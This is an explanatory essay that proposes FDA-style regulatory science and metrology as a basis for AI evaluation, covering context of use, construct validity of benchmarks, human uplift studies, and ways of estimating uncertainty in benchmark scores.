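# Regulatory science as a model for measuring and evaluating AI

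## What regulatory science is and why it is proposed for AI

Regulatory science is research that develops the tests, reference materials and standards a regulator uses to judge whether, for example, a drug is safe or a medical device works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has practised it under that name since about 2010. The agency oversees food, drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco, which account for roughly 20 cents of every dollar American consumers spend. The FDA's *Focus Areas of Regulatory Science* describes the work as "developing new tools, standards, and approaches to assess the safety, efficacy, quality, and performance" of the products the agency regulates.

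That wording took time to settle. The National Academies' *Building a National Framework for the Establishment of Regulatory Science* (2011), a workshop summary, noted that no US regulator had issued an official definition, and collected several informal ones. The FDA's strategic plan of August 2011 has the present wording, and Tong (2026), a scientist at the agency's toxicology research centre, still uses it. The field has since spread well beyond the FDA. A global coalition for regulatory science research, which the FDA led from its founding in 2013, has 16 member agencies from 11 countries and the European Union.

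Regulatory science differs from both product research, which creates a drug, and regulation, which decides whether the drug may go on sale. Suppose a company's chemists develop a painkiller that might damage the liver. They are doing product research. Toxicologists who work out which blood test gives early and reliable warning of liver damage, for any drug, are doing regulatory science. The official who reads the test results and turns the application down is regulating. The FDA divides the labour in much the same way, with industry concentrating on products, universities on the underlying science, and the agency on test methods and models that support its evaluations. In an overview of its research, the FDA described the resulting science as a public good as well as the basis for particular decisions. A company whose product fails the liver test can still use the test on its next product,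 and so can its competitors.

### How the field took shape at the FDA

The FDA's *Innovation or Stagnation* (2004) sets out the concern behind regulatory science. It is usually called the Critical Path report, after the route it describes from laboratory idea to marketed product. Companies were submitting fewer new drugs for approval, even though spending on biomedical research was rising and scientists had sequenced the human genome a few years earlier. A compound entering Phase 1, the first round of tests in people, had an estimated 8 percent chance of reaching the market, down from about 14 percent historically. The investment needed to launch a drug had risen 55 percent in five years.

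The FDA blamed the tools used to evaluate drugs. Drug discovery had advanced quickly, but developers still assessed new compounds with animal toxicology and human trials that had changed little in decades, so they learned late and at great expense that a product was unsafe or did not work. The agency estimated that developers who became 10 percent better at identifying drugs that would fail before testing them in people could cut development costs by $100 million per drug. It called for a separate line of research into better, publicly available tools, such as laboratory assays, computer models and biomarkers (measurable signs in the body that stand in for an outcome).

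The failure rate does not prove the FDA's diagnosis. The same report cites authors who blame earlier screening methods for selecting poor candidates. A better test would not fix a weak drug, but it would expose the weakness sooner and save a great deal of money. The FDA's argument about its own position was stronger. A company sees its own failures, while the agency sees everyone's, most of them confidential, and can notice when the same problem causes one product after another to fail.

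In 2010 the agency widened this programme into a general initiative, which it described in *Moving Regulatory Science into the 21st Century*. Its strategic plan, published a year later, set eight priority areas, including modernising toxicology, readiness for emerging technologies and the study of how consumers make decisions (FDA, 2011). Regulators had relied for years on toxicology models and safety assays, but in the plan's toxicology chapter the agency conceded that the predictive accuracy of many of them was still uncertain and that they needed to be checked against actual harm in people and animals.

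For medical devices, the FDA's Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories does this work, running about 150 research projects in some 20 programme areas, including AI. *CDRH lab chief encourages stakeholders to suggest regulatory science tools*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports how the office's director, Ed Margerrison, explained its purpose at a conference. Margerrison worried most that a promising product would reach the agency and the agency would have no way to evaluate it. Margerrison estimated that having a standard halves reviewers' questions, because they don't need to ask how a company tested its device or whether the test was any good, and can ask how good the device is.

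The office used to publish mainly papers, but it now puts much of its effort into the FDA's public *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*, which holds about 150 laboratory methods, datasets, computer models and physical test objects. One entry is a method for measuring how much an endoscope distorts its picture, and another is a loop of tubing for testing whether a catheter causes blood to clot. Use of the tools is voluntary, and they fill gaps where no recognised standard exists. They are peer-reviewed but lack "qualification", the FDA's formal decision that anyone may rely on a tool for a stated purpose.

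M-SYNTH, which the office published in July 2024, is a catalogue tool for testing AI software that looks for tumours in mammograms. It consists of 45,000 synthetic X-ray images. The FDA's scientists generated computer models of breasts in four grades of density, inserted a mass into half of them, and simulated the X-ray. They varied the radius of the mass (5, 7 or 9 millimetres, though the largest does not fit in the two densest breast types), its density relative to the surrounding tissue, and the radiation dose, from 20 to 100 percent of the clinical recommendation. That makes 150 combinations with 300 images each. Because the scientists placed every mass themselves, they know the right answer for every image. The right answer is rarely certain with real patients, and testers may have to rely on the opinion of a panel of radiologists.

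A reviewer may receive applications from two companies, each reporting how well its detector performed on its own patients. The higher score may reflect better software or easier cases. Testing both detectors on M-SYNTH would remove that ambiguity and show where each begins to fail, for instance on small masses in dense tissue.

To test the tool, the scientists trained neural networks to detect masses and scored them by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random image with a mass higher than a random image without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The networks did better on larger and denser masses and usually did worst in the densest breasts, as clinical experience would predict. Networks trained only on images from real patients scored lower on the synthetic images but showed similar trends. These results are decent evidence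 that M-SYNTH can be used to compare detectors, but weak evidence about how often a given detector will miss a tumour in a clinic. The FDA accordingly warns in the tool's entry in the *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* that the dataset cannot fully replace real patient data.

### Measurement science and AI evaluation

Regulatory science relies on metrology, the older science of measurement, which covers units, calibration (checking an instrument against a known reference) and stating uncertainty. When a bathroom scale shows 70 kilograms, the reading can be trusted because metrology provides an agreed definition of the kilogram, a series of checks that connects the scale to it, and an estimate of how far off the reading may be. National measurement institutes, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, are responsible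 for this work.

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do or causes, carried out by a stated procedure. The commonest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outsiders use to compare models. *FDARxBench* (2026) is a convenient example because its makers built it with FDA staff who assess generic drugs, and who do so by comparing each application with an approved reference drug. It contains more than 17,000 questions about the official labels of medicines. The paper's example is "Does Zorvolex cause cancer in mice in the long-term?" (Zorvolex is a painkiller.)

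The scoring puts correctness, provenance and safe abstention ahead of fluent prose. For the Zorvolex question, correctness means agreeing with the label, and provenance means basing the answer on the relevant passage of the label rather than on something the model learned elsewhere. Safe abstention means declining to answer when the label does not settle the question. The researchers found that models repeatedly failed on provenance and safe abstention.

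A benchmark usually reduces judgements about a model to a single figure. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, its accuracy is 80 percent, which looks like a reading from an instrument. The percentage alone doesn't show how much it would change if someone reworded the questions or ran the test again, which a metrologist would want to know. It also doesn't show whether the model is safe to rely on when an actual application comes in, which would concern an FDA assessor.

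### The case for carrying the practice over to AI

The fullest general argument is in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities. The paper argues that fixed benchmarks and one-off audits cannot give assurance about how a system will perform for different users in different settings, although companies and governments already use benchmark scores to make such judgements. It describes a science as having theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments whose results are consistent and hold outside the laboratory, and a habit of refining both. AI developers instead produce benchmarks quickly and expect each to be of little use within months.

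The proposed remedy draws on older fields. The proposal holds that tests should track real-world harm, as drug regulators do when they collect reports of side effects after a product goes on sale. Such reports revealed heart inflammation in some young men after COVID-19 vaccination. The proposal also holds that measures should improve with use. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, and physicists learned what temperature was by trying to reconcile them. Car safety work changed in a similar way, shifting its focus from drivers' errors to the "crashworthiness" of vehicles and then, in Europe, to pedestrian safety.

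Their last lesson is that all this needs permanent institutions. They cite an official US estimate that car safety measures saved some 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. But Ralph Nader, the campaigner whose account they follow, gave much of the credit to enforcement, including the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres. The agency used crash tests to identify dangerous cars and legal powers to take them off the road. This history supports a slightly different conclusion from theirs, that we should expect only part of the benefit from AI measurement alone.

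A second argument comes from inside the US government, from three staff at NIST's AI testing centre, which was called CAISI until 2026 and is now CAISSI. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on its research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone establish that the measurement is valid. For example, a claim about a model's "mathematical reasoning" may rest on its accuracy at answering a set of mathematics problems. That accuracy may reflect mathematical reasoning, but evaluators need to show that it does. Other problems they list are results published without error bars and scores with no human performance for comparison.

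Keller and colleagues do not say how many evaluations fall short. On a related weakness, Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. The survey is now three years old, so it is better evidence of the field's early practice than of its current practice.

Legislators have begun to require evaluations that nobody has fully specified. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) takes the European Union's AI Act as its main case. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but offers little guidance on what those protocols should contain. The FDA has found that gaps in the science can make a standard hard or even impossible to write,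 and it does much of its research to fill them. This is probably the most practical reason for anyone who has to apply Article 55 to take an interest in regulatory science.

In medicine, the proposal uses the FDA's own term, "regulatory science". Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, call for an international programme of regulatory science on the language models that hospitals are adopting. They note that researchers have mostly tested these models on licensing examinations and tidy case descriptions. When one team tried several openly available models on real cases, all of them did worse than clinicians at diagnosis and at following treatment guidelines. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well have closed the gap, but the examinations are still inadequate tests because they failed to reveal it. *From Black-Box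 Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) makes a similar argument from metrology. It argues that clinical AI should meet a standard equivalent to the one for measuring instruments, which must be calibrated and confirmed to suit their purpose before they enter clinical practice.

The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation critical of the AI industry, judged that the FDA's approach transfers best to specific applications, where a regulator can check whether a product does its stated job safely. For the general-purpose models underneath, it thought that identifying all the potential harms in advance by testing might be intractable, and suggested that financial regulation might be a better guide. This objection applies most strongly to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. However, AI Now was discussing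 approval before sale, and a government can do the kind of measurement research the FDA does without requiring licences. Better measurement would help with harms that people have already thought of, such as assistance with cyberattacks, but the objection still holds for harms nobody has imagined, which measurement does much less to address.

Anyone building this capacity for AI would have the following work to do, in roughly this order:

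1. Decide what to measure, and for which decision.
2. Work out how large the error in the result may be.
3. Tie results to a common reference.
4. Compare results between laboratories, and check that each laboratory is competent.
5. Get a regulator to accept the method.
6. Organise the work and share its cost, including among rival companies.
7. Plan for the years it is likely to take.
8. Keep the tests valid as models change.

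The FDA and the measurement institutes have long experience with all eight, but the products they work with differ from AI in three main ways. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and people routinely apply it to tasks it wasn't designed for. It changes within months, whereas a drug remains the same molecule as long as it is sold. No settled theory explains how the model works, so developers cannot easily trace its behavior to the choices they made in building it.

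## Deciding what to measure and for which decision

Before running a test, someone has to write down which decision the result will inform. The decision determines the context of use, the stated purpose and conditions for which people may rely on a tool's results. It also determines the measurand, which is the quantity to be measured, specified precisely enough that two laboratories would measure the same thing. "Blood pressure" is too vague to be a measurand because it changes with posture and time of day. The average of two systolic readings taken from the upper arm after five minutes' rest in a chair comes much closer.

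The decision comes first because it determines how good the measurement has to be. A home blood pressure monitor that reads slightly high is good enough for telling someone to see a doctor, but a company running a drug trial would need something better to measure whether its drug lowers blood pressure.

### When an accurate measurement misleads

The FDA distinguishes two checks on a medical test. Analytical validation establishes that the test measures its quantity accurately and consistently, and clinical validation establishes that the quantity identifies or predicts the outcome that matters. A test that measures its quantity very well can still have no clinical value. To validate a blood test for liver damage analytically, a laboratory might add known amounts of a liver enzyme to samples and check that the test finds them. To validate it clinically, researchers would have to follow patients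 and see whether those with high readings turned out to have damaged livers.

Clinical validation matters a great deal for surrogate endpoints, which researchers measure in a trial in place of the outcome patients care about. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke because, in many trials, drugs that lowered it also prevented strokes. Surrogates can save years, because trials that measure strokes or deaths directly have to be long and large.

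In the 1980s, extra heartbeats looked to cardiologists like another good surrogate. Heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced many extra beats, and a portable recorder could count those beats over a day. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed these drugs assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test this. Doctors first tried each patient on encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, to find one that removed at least 80 percent of the extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone in the main comparison.

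In the final report on encainide and flecainide, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug died over an average of ten months, against 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Arrhythmia, which doctors expected the drugs to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. They later stopped a follow-up trial of moricizine, in which 17 of the 665 patients taking the drug died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks, against 3 of the 660 not taking it.

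The recorders worked, and patients with extra heartbeats were at higher risk. But nobody had shown that removing those beats with a drug would lower the risk, and these drugs could trigger fatal rhythms. An AI benchmark could fail in a similar way. Its scores may track a real ability across today's models but stop tracking it once developers train their models to score well.

### The FDA's seven steps for AI models

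The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies the idea of a context of use to AI. This draft guidance sets out seven steps for companies to establish that an AI model is credible when they use it to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency adapted the ideas behind the first three steps from an engineering standard for computer simulations of medical devices.

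One of its two examples is a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to identify who can safely go home. Step 1 is to define the question, which here is who counts as low risk and doesn't need to stay. Step 2 is to define the context of use, including the model's role and scope. Its role is to predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Its scope is wide because its predictions alone will determine who goes home.

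Step 3 is to assess the risk of relying on the model. The FDA combines the model's influence, or how much of the evidence for the decision comes from it, with the consequence of a wrong decision. Both are high for Drug A, where someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from proper treatment. In the other example, an AI system inspects images of vials of an injectable Drug B to check that they hold the right volume. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its overall risk is medium.

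Step 4 is to plan how to gather the evidence, with stricter criteria for riskier models. The plan should explain how the company kept its test data separate from its training data, for instance by taking the test data from a different clinical trial. It should also describe the method used to determine the correct answers and how well that method performs. If a person works with the model, the FDA wants the company to evaluate the two together.

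Step 5 is to carry out the plan, and step 6 is to report the results and any departures from the plan. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously, collect more training data, put controls in place or change the modelling approach. Failing that, it has to revise or abandon the context of use.

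The guidance is not binding, and the FDA does not appear to have finalised it. The FDA's website still listed it as a draft in June 2026, as did the US health department's guidance database in late July.

Steps 1 to 3 would carry over to most AI evaluations with little change, but step 4 is harder. The makers of Drug A can compare their model's predictions with people's reactions in earlier trials, whereas someone who wants to know whether a chatbot could help with a chemical attack has almost no outcomes to use for comparison.

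### Whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim

AI researchers usually discuss this problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot check a personality test by observing personality directly. Checking a benchmark's construct validity is roughly like clinically validating a blood test, except that researchers measuring a concept such as "reasoning" have no patients whose outcomes they can compare with the test results.

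In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how developers of 445 language model benchmarks decided what to measure. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and cut these to 2,189 with a keyword search. A language model then narrowed them to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 by hand and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

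About 78 percent of the papers defined what their benchmark measured, but 48 percent of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 41 percent relied at least partly on artificial ones, such as questions about the beliefs of people in a fictional conversation. About a third of the papers compared models with a human baseline, and 16 percent included statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

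Bean and colleagues illustrated a validity check with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems that its makers proposed as a probe of informal reasoning. A model needs to read the problem, reason about it and do the arithmetic, and a low score doesn't show which of these went wrong. Models have also done markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues still judged GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems, but they were concerned about treating that performance as a measure of logical reasoning.

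The review covers what researchers wrote about their benchmarks up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A benchmark can also be a good test even if its paper doesn't discuss validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They reasoned that two benchmarks for the same concept should rank models in a similar order, and that benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because models' scores barely differed and four because of formatting problems.

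Safety benchmarks for the same concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often produced rankings that had little relation to one another, and some pairs ranked models in roughly opposite orders. Capability benchmarks agreed well, but about as well across concepts as within them, so a "knowledge" benchmark and a "reasoning" benchmark may measure much the same thing. A shared score format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, predicted the similarity of two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

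Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may also reflect reasoning ability. One question reads: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model may pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model, so apparent progress on bias may partly be progress on reasoning.

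Weak agreement between tests does not prove that any of them is bad. The researchers point out that "safety" and "bias" may each cover several things that needn't go together. But someone choosing between two models by their bias scores needs to know which of those things the scores refer to. In the same check, benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, measured something clearly different from benchmarks for refusal, as their designers intended.

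### From a worry to a measurand

Officials tend to put the question in a form such as "can this model help a novice cause serious chemical or cyber harm?" As it stands, nobody can measure that. It also joins two questions that need different tests. A cyber test can take place on a simulated network, where a successful break-in leaves a record, but the chemical question eventually leads to a laboratory bench. For the chemical half, an evaluator might write down the following:

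- **Decision:** whether to release the model to the public with its present safeguards or to strengthen them first.
- **Context of use:** adults with no chemistry training beyond school, who use the ordinary chat interface for two weeks with the safeguards on. The result does not apply to trained chemists, or to copies of the model without safeguards.
- **Measurand:** the difference in success rate between novices who have the model as well as the web and novices who have only the web. Success means producing a harmless compound of comparable difficulty to a stated purity.
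- **Proxy test:** a set of expert-written chemistry questions that the model answers alone.

The evaluator should also state in advance how large a difference would change the decision. Otherwise, they will be strongly tempted to choose this threshold after seeing the result.

A human uplift study is an experiment of the kind described under "measurand". Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how they do. If 25 of 100 novices succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If researchers tested only the people who had the model, they would find a 25 percent success rate but couldn't tell how many of those people would have succeeded with a search engine instead.

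Uplift studies are the closest thing AI evaluation has to a clinical endpoint, because they measure what people manage to do. They still fall short of one, because the harmless compound stands in for a dangerous one and a real attacker would also need materials, a motive and a way to avoid detection. The studies are also slow and expensive, since they need volunteers, supervision and often a laboratory. Keller and colleagues list measuring uplift in physical tasks, such as realistic biological laboratory work, as an open question.

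Their centre, CAISSI, has begun work on the method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft, numbered SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 ("SI" means super intelligence). Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so there is no settled official procedure yet. The centre had already asked for comments on a separate draft about tests without human participants, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Separate documents make sense because a question set and a trial with people measure different quantities.

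DualChem is a proxy test of this sort. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI built it with CAISSI and released it in October 2026. Experts compiled its 600 questions on topics like molecular design and synthesis procedures, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time; the best reached roughly 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dual-use. They did not refuse more often where the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale's researchers had expected them to.

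Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. However, the reported figures cover only the models' answers, not what a novice did with them. A model that scores 67 percent might be of little use to a beginner who cannot carry out the practical steps, while a lower-scoring model might be very good at working out why an attempt failed. Counting extra heartbeats likewise did not show whether a treatment prevented deaths.

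Closing this gap would take several kinds of evidence. For the analytical part, chemists would have to agree on the right answers, and repeated runs would have to give similar scores. Researchers would then need to run uplift studies on several models with different DualChem scores to see whether the higher-scoring models gave novices more help. Experts would also need to judge whether the harmless compound is a fair substitute for the dangerous one. Until then, DualChem suits a narrower context of use, such as choosing which models to test in an uplift study, though a low score should not automatically exempt a model.

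### Models without a single purpose

The idea of a context of use can still apply to a general-purpose model, even though the model has no single intended use.

The usual reply is that the context belongs to the evaluation, not the model. The FDA draft follows this approach by tying the context of use to one question that a model helps to answer. If a company used the same model to sort trial participants and to inspect vials, it would write two contexts of use and might arrive at two different risk ratings. Similarly, in August 2026 NIST published a draft method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". The reason for the method, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*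 (2026), is that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between fields.

The reply works well for a hospital or a bank, which chooses a use and can hold its staff to it, but much less well for the decision to release a model to the public. The makers of Drug A control how their model's predictions are used, but a developer that releases a chatbot permits thousands of uses at once, and one that publishes the model itself cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. The FDA faces a mild form of this problem, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the agency never reviewed, though doctors are trained and the drug's effects have already been studied.

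An evaluator can still list the gravest harms and write a context of use for each, but it is hard to know what to infer about everything not on the list. Keller and colleagues treat it as an open question how far results carry from one domain to another, and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. In the rankings that Desai and colleagues compared, models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on others, which gives some reason to generalize about capabilities. There is much less reason to generalize about safety, because even benchmarks for the same concept often disagree. A developer that has tested for chemical and cyber misuse can therefore report what it found under those conditions, but it has little basis for calling the model safe in general.

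## Working out the uncertainty of a benchmark score

Suppose a developer has decided to strengthen its safeguards if a model scores at least 84 percent on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the model scores 80. If the score could be wrong by 1 point, the developer can leave the safeguards as they are. If it could be wrong by 5 points, the developer can't tell whether the model has reached the threshold. Metrologists have an agreed procedure for working out how large the error may be, and most of it applies to benchmarks.

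### The metrologists' procedure

The procedure comes from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, published by the JCGM, a joint committee of international measurement and standards organisations. The Guide distinguishes error from uncertainty. Error is the gap between a result and the true value, which nobody can know exactly. Uncertainty is the spread of values the quantity could reasonably have, given what the laboratory knows.

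A laboratory first writes down how its result depends on the quantities that go into it, then lists everything that could make those quantities wrong. It expresses the uncertainty from each source as a standard deviation, which the Guide calls a standard uncertainty. A Type A estimate comes from the statistics of repeated observations. If n readings have a standard deviation s, their average has a standard uncertainty of s/√n. A Type B estimate comes from other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments. If the laboratory knows only that an error lies within ±a, and has no reason to think any value in that range is more likely than another, the standard uncertainty is a/√3.

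One of the Guide's examples is a voltage measured repeatedly with a digital voltmeter. The scatter of the readings gives their average a Type A uncertainty of 12 microvolts. According to the manufacturer, the meter may be off by up to 15 microvolts in either direction, which gives a Type B uncertainty of 15/√3, or 8.7 microvolts. The combined uncertainty is the root of the sum of the squares, √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 microvolts. Because of the squaring, the largest source dominates, so removing the meter's error completely would only reduce the combined uncertainty from 15 to 12 microvolts.

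The general rule for independent errors is:

u² = c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + c₃²u₃² + …

Here u is the combined standard uncertainty, u₁, u₂ and so on are the separate standard uncertainties, and each c is a sensitivity, meaning how far the result moves when its input changes by one unit. NIST's *Combining uncertainty components* explains that about 68 percent of the possible values lie within one standard uncertainty of the result if they follow a bell curve. Most users want more assurance, so the laboratory multiplies u by a coverage factor k and reports the result as y ± ku. A factor of 2 covers about 95 percent of the values and a factor of 3 about 99 percent. The uncertainty budget lists the sources of uncertainty, their sizes and the combined figure.

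The simple sum is wrong when errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together. Each pair of correlated inputs adds a term, 2c₁c₂u₁₂, where u₁₂ is the covariance of their errors. Suppose a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects the ten in series. The simple sum gives an uncertainty of √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32 ohms. But any error in the reference shifts all ten values in the same direction, so the errors add in full and the correct uncertainty is 1 ohm.

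### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

An evaluator drawing up an uncertainty budget for a benchmark score has to begin by defining the measurand (the quantity being measured), because "the model's accuracy" could refer to two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions that its makers could have written.

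The second quantity is harder to pin down, because the questions in the benchmark may happen to be a little easier or harder than the rest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for it:

variance of the score = (between-question variance + within-question variance / runs) / questions

The between-question variance arises because some questions are easier for a model than others. The within-question variance arises because a model chooses its words partly at random, so it often answers the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Running the benchmark again averages out only the within-question variance. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the between-question variance drops out of the formula.

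Take a constructed example in which a model answers 80 percent of 500 questions correctly over five runs. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Suppose that 0.11 of this lies between questions and 0.05 within them. The standard error, which is the standard uncertainty of an average, comes out as follows:

- **For the 500 fixed questions:** √((0.05/5)/500) = 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points.
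- **For the wider population:** √((0.11 + 0.05/5)/500) = 0.0155, or 1.55 points.

The population figure would be 1.79 points with a single run and 1.48 with an unlimited number of runs. An evaluator who has already done five runs therefore gains very little from more runs and should add questions instead.

Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, without stating which accuracy they mean. According to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, this method is valid for generalized accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. In the example, it would give 1.55 points instead of the correct 0.45. The choice of accuracy can change a conclusion, since two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population of questions.

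For generalized accuracy, the report proposes generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, a GLMM for a benchmark assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly. An AI model with an ability of 1.4 has about an 80 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 60 percent chance on a question of difficulty 1. The evaluator estimates each AI model's ability directly but assumes that the difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. The word "mixed" refers to this combination.

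Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and their co-authors tried the method on simulated data and on 22 frontier models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimates of generalized accuracy were nearly the same whichever method was used, but the intervals were widest for the simple average, narrower for averaging over repeated runs, and narrowest for the GLMM. The GLMM's extra precision depends on its assumptions being roughly right. If they are not, the interval could be narrow but in the wrong place, which is worse than a wide interval, so evaluators should check the assumptions that can be tested against the data.

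GLMMs also give information about the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent on two tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid logic. Their answers to each table question were more consistent from run to run than their answers to each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions.

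Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, points out that a company can work around tasks a model always fails, but not around failures that strike different tasks each time. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how consistent their failures are. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models and found that consistency and related qualities had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily.

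Miller's formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the estimated standard error on DROP from 0.44 points to 1.34. On MGSM, which contains translations of each mathematics problem into several languages, it raised the estimate from 0.86 to 1.62.

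Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, to remove run-to-run variation. At temperature zero, a model that had a 60 percent chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will answer it correctly every time, and if the chance was 40 percent, it will fail every time. The variation within questions disappears, but the variation between them grows. In Miller's example, where the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the variation between questions triples. Changing the temperature also means that the evaluator measures a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

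A harder problem is that benchmark questions are not a random sample from a population. Experts write the questions they can think of, and often discard those that models answer easily. The interval for generalized accuracy therefore applies to further questions that the same people would write in the same way, not to the questions users ask.

### What prompts and graders add

The formula accounts for the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers. The evaluator also chooses how to word the instructions and who or what marks the answers, and both choices can change the score.

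*International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) provides some useful data on prompts. It reports the third joint exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes and offices. In the cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, the European Union and Australia tested two openly available models, labelled E and F, as agents that could run commands and write code to complete a task. The tasks came from two benchmarks of hacking puzzles, InterCode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). The teams made ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time.

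Two common prompt additions meant to improve performance lowered the scores of two models on InterCode. Model E succeeded in 67.5 percent of attempts with the standard prompt, 62.0 percent when told to reason through the problem, and 62.8 percent when given step-by-step instructions and a worked example. Model F's success rates were 56.5, 55.6 and 50.8 percent, respectively.

The analysts then fitted a hierarchical model, a relative of the GLMM, to the results from all the variations together and found no significant effect of the prompt. The two findings are compatible because the hierarchical model estimated an effect across both benchmarks, and on Cybench, where both models succeeded in only about a tenth of attempts, no prompt changed the average by more than 1.5 points. A non-significant result also doesn't show that the effect is zero. Under the worst prompt, Model F's success rate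 on InterCode had a standard deviation of 5.5 points between attempts. For an average of ten attempts, that falls to about 1.7 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

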